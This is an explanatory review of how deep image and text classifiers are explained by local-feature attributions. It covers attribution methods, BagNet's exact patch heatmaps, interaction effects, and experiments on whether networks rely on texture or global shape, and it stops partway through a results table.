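# Explaining the decisions of deep networks by local features: methods, evidence and limits

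## What it means to explain a decision by local features

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most strong image and text classifiers are deep networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic units whose millions of settings come from training on examples. Even if a deep network classifies nearly every photograph correctly, its owner may have no idea why it gave any particular answer.

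One common way to explain a network's decision is to identify the parts of the input that produced it, such as patches of a photograph or words in an email. These parts are called local features, and each is given a number, its attribution, for how much it contributed. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the aim as understanding how the components of one input relate to the model's prediction. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation is a short list in which sneezing and headache have positive weights and the absence of fatigue has a negative one. A doctor can check this list against medical knowledge.

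### Why the output is hard to trace

An image classifier with a thousand classes computes a thousand scores for each image. These scores are the logits. A last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$. Explanation methods often use the logit rather than the probability, because the probability of "dog" can rise when only the score for "cat" falls. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) encountered this problem when generating images to maximise one class, so they used the logit.

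Brendel and Bethge (2019) point out in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* that the effect of any part of the input on a unit inside a deep network depends on the state of many other parts, and that the unit's effect on later layers depends in turn on many other units. A patch's contribution to the logit may therefore have no single value, since the same patch might contribute a lot beside one neighbour and nothing beside another. There would be little to explain if the logit were a weighted sum of pixel values, because each pixel would then contribute its weight times its value, whatever the other pixels were.

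### Two meanings of "local"

The word "local" has two meanings in this literature. A local feature covers a small part of the input, such as a patch or a word. A local approximation holds near one input and may fail farther away.

A method can be local in one sense but not the other. BagNet, an image classifier that adds up evidence from small patches, has local features, but its sum is exact for every image, not just near a particular one. Conversely, one could slightly vary the overall brightness and sepia tone of a photograph and fit a linear model to the network's response. The fit would hold only near that photograph, but both features describe the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues use sepia to illustrate a limit of their own method, since a list of image regions cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned images "retro".

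A "local" explanation can depend on how the model behaves far from the input. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a function of two variables that equals $2x_2^2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. With $x_2$ fixed at 2, the output jumps from −4 to 8 as $x_1$ passes zero and is flat everywhere else, so one would expect $x_1$ to matter most close to the jump. The paper applies two popular local methods, LIME, which fits a linear model around a single input, and SHAP, which builds on a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff. Both gave $x_1$ an attribution of the same size however far the input was from the jump, because they compare the input with samples from the whole population, which brings in the model's global behaviour.

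Shrinking the neighbourhood can also cause problems. In the same experiment, a straight-line fit close to the input was misleading because, for $x_1$ just below zero, it gave $x_2$ a positive weight although $x_2$ lowers the output there. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) proves that, for data on three concentric spheres, a linear explanation at a point on one of them either fits badly or covers an extremely small share of the data. An explanation that holds for almost no other input is local enough, but it is hard to learn much from it.

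### The additive form

Divide the input into $d$ parts and give each a switch $z_j$, which is 1 if part $j$ is present and 0 if it is absent. An additive explanation is a model of the form

$$g(z) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j z_j$$

where $w_j$ is the attribution of part $j$ and $b$ is the score with every part absent. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six methods with quite different origins, LIME among them, all produce explanations of this form.

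Switching off a patch of an image means choosing something to put in its place, because an image network needs a full grid of pixels. For text, "absent" can mean a word count of zero, but for images people have used grey, black, or the average of the neighbouring pixels. This replacement is called the baseline, and changing it can give the patches different weights, even for the same network and photograph.

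The additive model is appealing because it needs only 51 numbers to cover the roughly $10^{15}$ on-off combinations of fifty image regions. It assumes that a region contributes the same amount whichever other regions are present. Many methods also guarantee that $b$ and the weights add up exactly to the network's output on the original input. This guarantee is weak, since one can split any total into parts that sum to it. Matching the network when some switches are on and others off is a harder test for $g$.

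### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one, and its fidelity is the degree to which it reproduces the complex model's outputs. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) computes fidelity in the same way as accuracy, but with the complex model's predictions in place of the true labels. The result depends on which inputs are tested, so Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, define local fidelity as the surrogate's accuracy on points within a stated radius of the input. On a toy dataset with two features, LIME's surrogates agreed with the classifier less well at small radii than at large ones, although a local method should agree better at small radii.

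*Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) trained random forests, which are collections of decision trees, to predict a language model's essay grades from observable features of the writing alone. On essays held back from fitting, the forests accounted for 81 to 95 percent of the variation in the model's grades ($R^2$ of 0.81 to 0.95). Small linear combinations of features did worse.

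Explaining a model's decision does not show whether the decision is correct. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) notes that a good surrogate also copies the model's errors and spurious cues. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports linear surrogates that tracked a network closely but predicted the real data worse than the network did, and in some cases worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

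Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can match a model's outputs without being faithful, as an example from *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) shows. Most models that predict reoffending depend on age and criminal history and do not take race as an input. Because both are correlated with race in the datasets, a surrogate with a rule about race could mimic the predictions quite well, but the rule would misdescribe how the model computes them. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) applies the same distinction to pairs of language models, with one score for agreement on outputs and another for agreement on which inputs drive them.

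Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human ratings nor users' performance can test faithfulness. They worry most about a judge who receives a risk prediction with a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

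Researchers cannot directly observe a network's "reasoning" in a form they could compare with a heatmap, so they use proxies. A typical one is to erase the parts of the input with the highest attributions and check that the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that such proxies rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to fail somewhere, since an approximation loses information by definition, so they ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. That seems to be the only workable standard. They also point out that heatmaps assume different parts of the input contribute independently.

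### Four ways to find the weights

Occlusion masks one region of the input at a time and measures how far the network's score for a class falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made that probability drop sharply, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball".

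The gradient measures how fast the score changes as each pixel is changed very slightly on its own. Simonyan and colleagues used these rates as the weights of a linear approximation around one image, and one backward pass through the network computes them all. The method fails where the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of $f(x) = 1 - \max(1-x, 0)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is responsible for the entire output.

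Their own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and multiplies by the distance each feature has moved:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example above, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, as it should be. The attributions always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued from axioms that the method is the natural choice. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since provided four sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients within a class of methods.

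*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) starts from the last convolutional layer of an image network. That layer holds a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, each showing where a learned pattern occurs. The method weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to its cells, adds the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values. It then stretches the resulting grid, which is 14 by 14 cells for VGG networks, over the photograph.

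These methods give different explanations of the same decision. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) shows nine attribution maps for the same network and the same photograph of a bird, and the maps differ markedly. Some of the differences may be due to error, but others would remain even if every method worked exactly as designed. An example with two patches is enough to show why.

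### Two patches that act together

Suppose a score equals $2A + B + 4AB$, where A and B are each 1 if the corresponding patch is present and 0 if it is absent. The last term is nonzero only when both patches are present. The table lists the four possible cases, with two additive approximations of the score beside them.

| Patches present | Score | Additive model with least squared error | Additive model with Integrated Gradients weights |
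|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| A only | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B only | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Both | 7 | 6 | 7 |

With both patches present, the score is 7. Removing A lowers it to 1, a drop of 6, and removing B lowers it to 2, a drop of 5. These drops sum to 11, but removing both patches lowers the score by only 7. The sum is too high by 4 because occlusion counts the joint term of 4 twice, once for each patch.

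No additive model fits all four cases. Fitting the first three rows requires $b = 0$, $w_A = 2$ and $w_B = 1$, which predicts 3 for the last row, 4 less than the actual value of 7. Other weights can reduce this error only by adding error to other rows. In any additive model, the value for both patches, minus the value for A alone, minus the value for B alone, plus the value for neither, is zero because the terms cancel. Here the same sum is 7 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 4, which is the interaction between A and B.

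The least-squares model is off by 1 in every row, and its $R^2$ is about 0.86. That would count as decent fidelity, and it is within the range the essay-grading forests reached. But a reader could not tell from the model's weights, 4 and 3, that the largest term in the score applies only when both patches are present.

If A and B can vary smoothly, the gradient with both present is 6 for A and 5 for B, the same as occlusion. Integrated Gradients, starting from neither, gives 4 for A and 3 for B. These sum correctly to 7, but A alone scores only 2. If A and B were two cells of a single feature map, Grad-CAM would average the gradients to 5.5 and give both cells that value, which erases the difference between them.

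Deng and colleagues describe this more generally. They split a network's output into its value at the baseline, an independent effect for each feature, and an interaction effect for each set of features that act together. Fourteen popular methods, including occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, differ in how they allocate those effects to individual features. In the two-patch case, the independent effects are 2 and 1. Occlusion adds the whole interaction effect to each of them, while Integrated Gradients adds half to each.

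There may be no single correct way to divide credit among features. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit, while a method that averages over the orders in which features can appear gives each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". An even split can also mislead. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of $X_1 + 2X_2X_3$, with all three variables equal to 1 and averaging zero in the population. The three variables receive equal Shapley values, the usual game-theoretic shares, although a change in $X_2$ or $X_3$ moves the output twice as far as the same change in $X_1$. The paper proposes treating $X_2$ and $X_3$ as one group with one attribution.

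Two patches have only one possible interaction, but ten patches form 1,013 sets of two or more, each of which could have its own. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that, for some simple polynomials with correlated features, any model with one attribution per feature must have at least a certain total error when features are added or removed in groups. Its calculations show this minimum growing exponentially with the number of features.

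A real network need not have strong interactions everywhere. To test for them, Brendel and Bethge mask well-separated areas of an image one at a time, add up the changes in the logit, and compare the sum with the change from masking all the areas at once. For the two-patch score, the sum is 11 and the change from masking both at once is 7. For a classifier that only adds up evidence from small patches, the two are equal on every image, provided the masked areas are far enough apart that no single patch overlaps two of them.

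## BagNet, an image classifier that adds up evidence from small patches

It is hard to tell from a deep network's internals whether its decision is close to a sum of contributions from small image patches. Brendel and Bethge instead built BagNet, a classifier that can only add up evidence from small patches, trained it on the same photographs as ordinary networks, and compared the two. This was the first direct test of whether small patches alone are enough to classify images as a deep network does. BagNet is named after an older family of image classifiers.

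### Counting visual words

The most successful image classifiers before deep networks worked roughly like a simple spam filter, which counts how often each word occurs in an email and ignores the order. *Introduction to the Bag of Features Paradigm for Image Classification and Retrieval* (O'Hara and Draper, 2011) describes the method. The program collects small patches from many training photographs, describes each patch by a list of numbers, and groups similar lists into clusters, called "visual words". Given a new photograph, it assigns each patch to the nearest cluster and counts the patches in each cluster. The classifier receives only these counts, so a patch's position and neighbours cannot affect the answer.

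Csurka, Dance and colleagues presented an early version in *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints* (2004). They described each patch with SIFT, which records the strength of edges in eight directions for each cell of a 4 by 4 grid, giving 128 numbers. Their 1,776 photographs yielded about 640,000 patches, and they clustered samples of these into 1,000 visual words. A linear classifier using the counts of these words got 15 percent of the photographs wrong on seven classes, including faces, trees and bikes. The error for faces was only 2 percent, which surprised them because the method uses almost no geometry. They expected that with more classes, unordered patches would no longer be distinctive enough, and the classifier would need to use the arrangement of the patches.

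Some later versions restored a little information about where the visual words appear. The spatial pyramid, which O'Hara and Draper also describe, counts visual words separately in each quarter of the image, then in each quarter of those quarters, and so on.

The standard test for such systems became an annual contest to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. An answer counts as correct if the right class is among the five that score highest, a measure known as top-5 accuracy. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the winners in 2010 and 2011 both used classifiers built on hand-designed patch descriptors. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the best error rate in those two years as 25.8 percent. In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet cut it to 16.4 percent, about ten points better than the runner-up.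 This made it natural to suppose that deep networks recognised objects in a different way, by taking in the whole picture, and BagNet tests that idea.

### How BagNet computes a score

BagNet is a modified ResNet-50, a widely used image network with 50 layers. Most of these layers are convolutions, which compute a new grid of values from an old one by applying the same small filter at every position. A 3×3 filter combines each position with its eight neighbours. Each such layer therefore widens a value's receptive field, the area of the photograph that can affect it. The receptive fields in the last layers of ResNet-50 are so large that one can no longer tie a value to a particular place in the photograph.

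Brendel and Bethge replaced most of the 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which use only one position and so don't widen the area of the image that each value depends on. As a result, each value in the last layer depends on a square of just $q \times q$ pixels. They trained three versions, with $q$ equal to 9, 17 and 33. The photographs measure 224 by 224 pixels, so a 33-pixel patch covers about 2 percent of the image and a 9-pixel patch less than 0.2 percent. Brendel explains on the project's code page, *bag of local features models*, that users don't need to cut up the image themselves, because running the network once on the whole photograph is equivalent to running it on each overlapping patch.

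For each patch $x_p$ the network computes 2,048 features, $h(x_p)$. A linear classifier turns these into a score for every class, and BagNet then takes a plain average over all $N$ patches:

$$S_c(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\big(w_c \cdot h(x_p) + b_c\big)$$

Here $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the weights and the constant for class $c$. The terms in the sum, laid out at the positions of their patches, form a heatmap for the class. An ordinary ResNet does these last two steps in the opposite order: it averages the features and then applies the linear classifier. Since both steps are linear, the order makes no difference to the result, and that is why BagNet's heatmap is exact. A patch's value, divided by $N$, is what the patch adds to the logit. Nobody has to fit a surrogate or choose a baseline to find it. (A baseline does come back if one asks what would happen without the patch, and the replacement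 would also change every other patch that overlaps it.)

The older classifiers have the same property if they apply a linear classifier to the counts. Unlike them, BagNet learns its patch descriptions during training and has no explicit visual words. Brendel and Bethge considered adding visual words but saw no gain in interpretability.

The heatmap shows exactly how much evidence each patch contributes, but $h$ is a deep network like any other, and the heatmap does not explain why it treats a particular 33 × 33 pixel patch as strong evidence for "flamingo". Brendel and Bethge acknowledge this limit and use "interpretability" to mean only the way evidence from patches combines into a decision. As $q$ grows, more of the computation happens within patches, where the heatmap cannot explain it. If a single patch covered the whole photograph, the sum would still be exact, but it would explain nothing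 because it would have only one term.

A linear last step is not enough to produce a heatmap like this one. Class activation maps, an earlier technique, also use an average followed by a linear classifier, but each cell of the map depends on features drawn from the whole image. Vision transformers have the same problem because they cut an image into patches and then repeatedly exchange information between them through a mechanism called attention. *SAP-ViT* (2026) describes a transformer for medical images that splits each logit into one term per patch. But by the last layer, attention has mixed information from other regions into every patch's features, so each term includes evidence from outside its patch, and the paper's mapping of the terms back to the image is only approximate.

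### How far patches alone can go

BagNet-33 reached 87.6 percent top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, and BagNet-17 reached 80.5 percent. Brendel and Bethge report that the best older bag-of-features classifiers reached about 75 percent. They describe BagNet-17 as matching AlexNet, although AlexNet's 2012 contest result corresponds to 83.6 percent. VGG-16, a popular 16-layer deep network, scored 90.1 percent in their tests, so BagNet-33 came within three points of it using patches that each cover 2 percent of the image. Csurka and colleagues had doubted that unordered patches would suffice for many more than seven classes, but they very nearly suffice for 1,000 if a deep network learns how to describe them.

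Top-5 accuracy is lenient, however. berenslab's *BagNets v2*, an updated release of the code with newly trained models, gives both measures:

| Patch size | Right class among the top five | Right class ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 33 pixels | 86.3% | 65.5% |
| 17 pixels | 80.8% | 58.3% |
| 9 pixels | 70.4% | 46.1% |

The new models match the original accuracies to within about a percentage point. They also fix a fault in the original BagNet-33, whose top-5 accuracy fell from 87.0 to 80.3 percent at reduced numerical precision because layers with weights near zero added noise. The original BagNets processed only about 155 images a second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because BagNets shrink the image less between layers.

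A similar experiment with a more recent kind of network gave a larger gap. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, removed attention from a small vision transformer, so that no patch could receive information from another, and averaged over the patches before classifying. On a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, this model ranked the right class first for 69.2 percent of images, compared with 78.2 percent for the unmodified transformer. The individual patches' top predictions within a single image often spread over the equivalent of more than 50 classes, and only pooling them gave the right answer. Murphy also trained models that could pass a limited amount of information between patches, and about one nat (1.4 bits) for every ten patches was enough to raise accuracy by one or two points.

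BagNet also seems to work by pooling many weak pieces of evidence. Brendel and Bethge replaced every value in BagNet-33's heatmaps with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 if it was below. For some thresholds, top-5 accuracy fell by only three to four points. So BagNet can keep most of its accuracy by counting the patches that contain evidence for a class, much as the older classifiers counted visual words. The exact strength of each patch's evidence matters less than one might think from a heatmap.

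### Fingers as evidence for a fish

Because the heatmaps show exactly how much each patch contributes, Brendel and Bethge could reliably find the patches in ImageNet's validation images that contributed most to a given class. For the tench, a large freshwater fish, many of the top patches showed human fingers against a greenish background. People who photograph a tench have usually just caught it and are holding it up.

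Fingers are a spurious cue, and BagNet's accuracy on tench photographs would not reveal that it relied on them. The cues for other classes were more plausible but just as local. BagNet recognised book jackets mainly by their text, and so confused them with T-shirts and websites with writing on them. It identified grooms by the transition from suit to neck. It also counted typewriter keys as evidence for a handheld computer, and easily mistook a flamingo's beak for a stork's.

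The heatmaps of whole photographs look more reassuring. In ten randomly chosen test images, most of the evidence lay on or around the object, such as the edges of a crib, the glowing rim of a carved pumpkin, or the eyes and legs of animals. The forest behind a deer contributed almost nothing. Evidence can trace the outline of a paddle because many separate patches each contain a bit of its edge. The sum would be the same if those patches were scattered across the picture, so the heatmaps don't show that the classifier has a notion of the object's shape.

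Brendel and Bethge also looked at photographs that both BagNet-33 and VGG-16 misclassified. In one, the correct label was "cleaver", but BagNet predicted "Granny Smith", a green apple. The three patches with the most evidence for the apple showed the rounded green edges of sliced cucumber. In another, the letters on a miniskirt led BagNet to predict "book jacket". These errors are understandable when each patch is only 33 pixels wide. The patches fully explain BagNet's errors, but they offer only a plausible guess about VGG-16's, and the quality of that guess depends on how similar the two networks are.

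### Five comparisons with ordinary networks

Brendel and Bethge trained BagNet on ImageNet's labels, not on another network's outputs. It is therefore not a surrogate in the usual sense, and any resemblance to VGG-16, ResNet or DenseNet (another family of deep image networks) has to be tested because training did not build it in. Brendel and Bethge made five comparisons and acknowledge that no single number could establish how similar the networks are.

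The simplest comparison is the correlation between the logits of BagNets and VGG-16, which was 0.70, 0.79 and 0.88 for BagNets with patches of 9, 17 and 33 pixels. The last figure means that a straight-line fit from BagNet-33's logits would account for about 77 percent of the variation in VGG-16's. That is high, but any two networks that have learned the same labels will give high scores to many of the same classes, so the figure would be easier to interpret alongside the correlation between two ordinary networks. Brendel and Bethge treat it as only a first hint, because it does not show how either network arrives at its logits.

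A second comparison tests whether other networks can also classify scrambled photographs. Moving patches around changes BagNet's sum only through the patches that straddle a cut. Cutting and shuffling an image would create artificial edges, so Brendel and Bethge used a texture-synthesis algorithm instead. It generates a new image in which VGG's internal features occur together as often as in the original, but in different places. The results look like wallpaper made from the photograph. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 90.1 percent on the originals to 79.4 percent on these texturised versions, many of which people find very hard to recognise.

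This is striking evidence that VGG-16 can classify images without their overall layout. However, the algorithm preserves exactly the statistics that VGG's own layers compute, which favours VGG. Some of those layers also have large receptive fields, so a texturised image may keep arrangements larger than any BagNet patch. The comparison covers only VGG because the algorithm does not work with ResNet or DenseNet, for reasons that Brendel and Bethge say are not fully understood.

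The third comparison is the test for interactions already described, which masks separated areas one at a time and then all at once. Let $\delta_i$ be the change to the image from masking square $i$. For a BagNet, if the masked squares are more than $q$ pixels apart,

$$S(x) - S\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(S(x) - S(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

Brendel and Bethge divided each image into a grid and masked every second square of every second row, about a quarter of the image, by filling each of these squares with its own average colour. For several networks and square sizes, they computed the correlation between the fall in the logit when the squares were masked together and the sum of the falls when each was masked separately. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks.

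Of the five comparisons, this one comes closest to the question because it examines how a network combines evidence and not just its final output. However, the correlation can be high even when patches interact strongly. In the two-patch example, the separate falls added up to 11 and the joint fall was 7. If another image gave 22 and 14, and a third 33 and 21, the correlation would be a perfect 1 despite a large interaction in every image. The test also leaves three quarters of each image unmasked. It can't detect an interaction between a masked square and an unmasked neighbour, because that interaction adds the same amount to both sides of the equation.

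For the fourth comparison, Brendel and Bethge plotted BagNet-33's accuracy on each ImageNet class against that of ordinary networks. Mostly the same classes were hard for both. This is weak evidence, since some classes are hard for any classifier, for instance because they look much like another class. Two networks can also have the same accuracy on a class while failing on different photographs.

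The last comparison tests whether the same places in an image matter to both kinds of network. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 squares of 8×8 pixels that a heatmap ranked highest, about 13 percent of the image, and recorded the probability the ordinary network still gave its original top class. The lower this probability, the more the masked squares mattered to that network. The table compares BagNet's heatmaps with three methods that compute attributions from the tested network itself: the gradient, Integrated Gradients, and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input.

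| Source of the heatmap | Tested on VGG-16 | Tested on ResNet-50 | Tested on ResNet-152 | Tested on DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.369 | 0.528 | 0.602 | 0.589 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.250 | 0.492 | 0.580 | 0.515 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.162 | 0.379 | 0.479 | 0.423 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.158 | 0.281 | 0.394 | 0.339 |
| BagNet-17 | 0.151 | 0.263 | 0.371 | 0.326 |
| BagNet-33 | 0.193 | 0.291 | 0.393 | 0.359 |

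BagNet's heatmaps did better than methods with full access to the network under test, except that DeepLIFT beat BagNet-33 on VGG-16. It is odd that a different model is a better guide to what matters in ResNet-50 than ResNet-50's own gradients. Part of the explanation may be that the gradient methods are poor guides. A heatmap could also score well here simply by finding the object, because covering a dog's face hurts any dog classifier, whether it adds up patches or checks how the eyes and nose fit together. The table establishes only that the parts of the image that matter to BagNet overlap with those that matter to the tested networks. The tested networks also differ a good deal from one another. Masking guided by the same BagNet-17 heatmaps left VGG-16 with an average probability of 0.151 and ResNet-152 with 0.371.

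### Whether ordinary networks work the same way

Brendel and Bethge suggest in their abstract that the gains of deep networks over older classifiers were "mostly achieved by better fine-tuning rather than by qualitatively different decision strategies". Later in the paper they say, more cautiously, that many networks trained on ImageNet follow a similar strategy at least in part. The evidence fits this second claim better.

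BagNet's accuracy shows that a model can classify most ImageNet images from small patches without knowing how they are arranged. A network that could use the arrangement might still do so. Agreement with BagNet on ordinary photographs cannot rule this out, because the parts of an object nearly always appear together in them. In the earlier two-patch example, if every photograph contains either both patches or neither, an additive model with weights 4 and 3 gives every photograph the correct score, 7 or 0. The interaction would show up only in an unusual image with one patch and not the other. Brendel and Bethge give an example of such an image, with five loose wheels and nothing else. A model that adds up patches would find more evidence for "bike" in this image than in a photograph of an actual bicycle.

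For that reason, the logit correlations and class-wise errors are weak evidence here, and the comparisons that alter the image are stronger evidence. In those comparisons, VGG-16 behaves much like a BagNet. It tolerates scrambling, distant parts of the image interact weakly, and masking the patches that matter to BagNet badly degrades its predictions. The deeper networks resemble a BagNet less. Brendel and Bethge acknowledge this and suggest that deeper networks take larger spatial relationships into account. The stronger interactions could come from using the layout of the whole object, but they could also come from local features somewhat larger than 33 pixels. In either case, a sum over small patches describes ResNet-152, the more accurate network, less well than it describes VGG-16.

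Networks limited to small patches also differ internally from networks that use more of the image. *Shape or Texture* (2021) found more units that encode texture in BagNets than in ResNet-50, and fewer that encode shape as the patches get smaller. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, trained networks with receptive fields from 11 to 227 pixels and compared which images each network represented as similar. The smaller a network's receptive field, the less its representations resembled those of the network whose receptive field covered the whole image. However, internal differences need not affect a network's answers. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) constructs a small transformer with an internal parameter that can take any nonzero value without changing any classification.

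The most direct test of the inference came from Brendel and Bethge's own laboratory, in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020), on which both are senior authors. ResNet-50 and BagNet-33 were trained to tell whether the main outline in a line drawing was closed or had a gap. The outline had three to nine straight segments and was surrounded by shorter distracting lines of one or two segments. The task seems to require following the whole outline. ResNet-50 got 99.95 percent right, but BagNet-33, which cannot follow a line for more than 33 pixels, still got close to 90 percent.

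BagNet's heatmaps showed that it recognized open outlines by short segments with a loose end. This worked because the segments of the distracting lines were all too long to fit inside a patch. To check whether ResNet-50 used the same shortcut, Funke and colleagues tested both networks on new drawings in which the distracting lines often had short segments too, so the shortcut no longer worked. BagNet failed on these drawings and ResNet-50 still did well, so ResNet-50 cannot have depended heavily on that cue.

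ResNet-50 had not learned what a closed outline is either. Its accuracy dropped almost to chance when the lines changed colour or thickness, which would hardly trouble a person. BagNet's explanation of its own decisions was correct and complete, but it did not apply to ResNet-50, which has nearly the same architecture and was trained on the same task. Funke and colleagues still found BagNet useful for the narrower purpose of checking whether a task that appears to need the whole picture has a local shortcut, as this one did, whether or not ResNet-50 used it.

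## Tests of whether image networks use the arrangement of parts

BagNet showed that small patches are enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, but it did not show that other networks classify them this way. Researchers cannot determine this from ordinary photographs, so they have made images in which the parts and their arrangement suggest different classes, or in which one is disrupted and the other kept. They have also trained vision transformers, a newer type of network, with little or no communication between patches.

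### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, had people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs), including ResNet-50 and VGG-16, classify images whose shape and texture belonged to different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these images from 16 everyday categories using style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9 percent of the time, ResNet-50's 22.1 percent and VGG-16's 17.2 percent. VGG-16 had also behaved much like a BagNet in Brendel and Bethge's comparisons.

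They use "texture" to mean a region whose statistics are the same everywhere, so a single bottle has a shape but many bottles side by side form a texture. A sum of patches works well for texture because the position of each patch within such a region does not matter. They use "shape" to mean all the contours of an object, including small ones, and a sum of patches can capture some of these too. The curve of a beak, for example, fits inside a 33-pixel patch, so BagNet can count it as evidence. It therefore helps to separate local shape (edges and contours within a small area) from global shape (the arrangement of the parts), because a sum of small patches can capture local shape but not global shape.

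Geirhos and colleagues also built Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet with every photograph repainted in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicts the class. Training a ResNet-50 on these images raised its share of shape choices in the first test from 22 to 81 percent. The network reached 79.0 percent top-5 accuracy on the repainted images, compared with only 48.9 percent for BagNet-33 and 10.0 percent for BagNet-9. Geirhos and colleagues took this as a sign that the repainted images force a network to combine information over long distances. That seems too strong, because BagNet-33 still had the right class among its top five of 1,000 for nearly half the images, so the local contours must have remained quite informative.

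A network can also prefer shape in this test without using the arrangement of parts. *The Shape of Events* (2026) cut photographs into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A network trained on Stylized-ImageNet lost about as much accuracy as an ordinary one.

The original percentages also depend on how the images were made, because the texture fills the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) blanked out the background and gradually restored it, and ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background returned. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that the percentages do not show how rarely networks recognise either cue. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes to choose from, convolutional networks on average identified the shape in 4 percent of the images and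 the texture in 21 percent. They also made a clearer set of images that present each cue on its own. On these, ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, almost even, compared with 0.77 on the original images.

### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories and measured how much accuracy remained after each change. They cut each photograph into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and used a 6×6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, seeing each image for a fifth of a second. The table gives the remaining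 accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
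| CLIP, a vision transformer trained on captioned images | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

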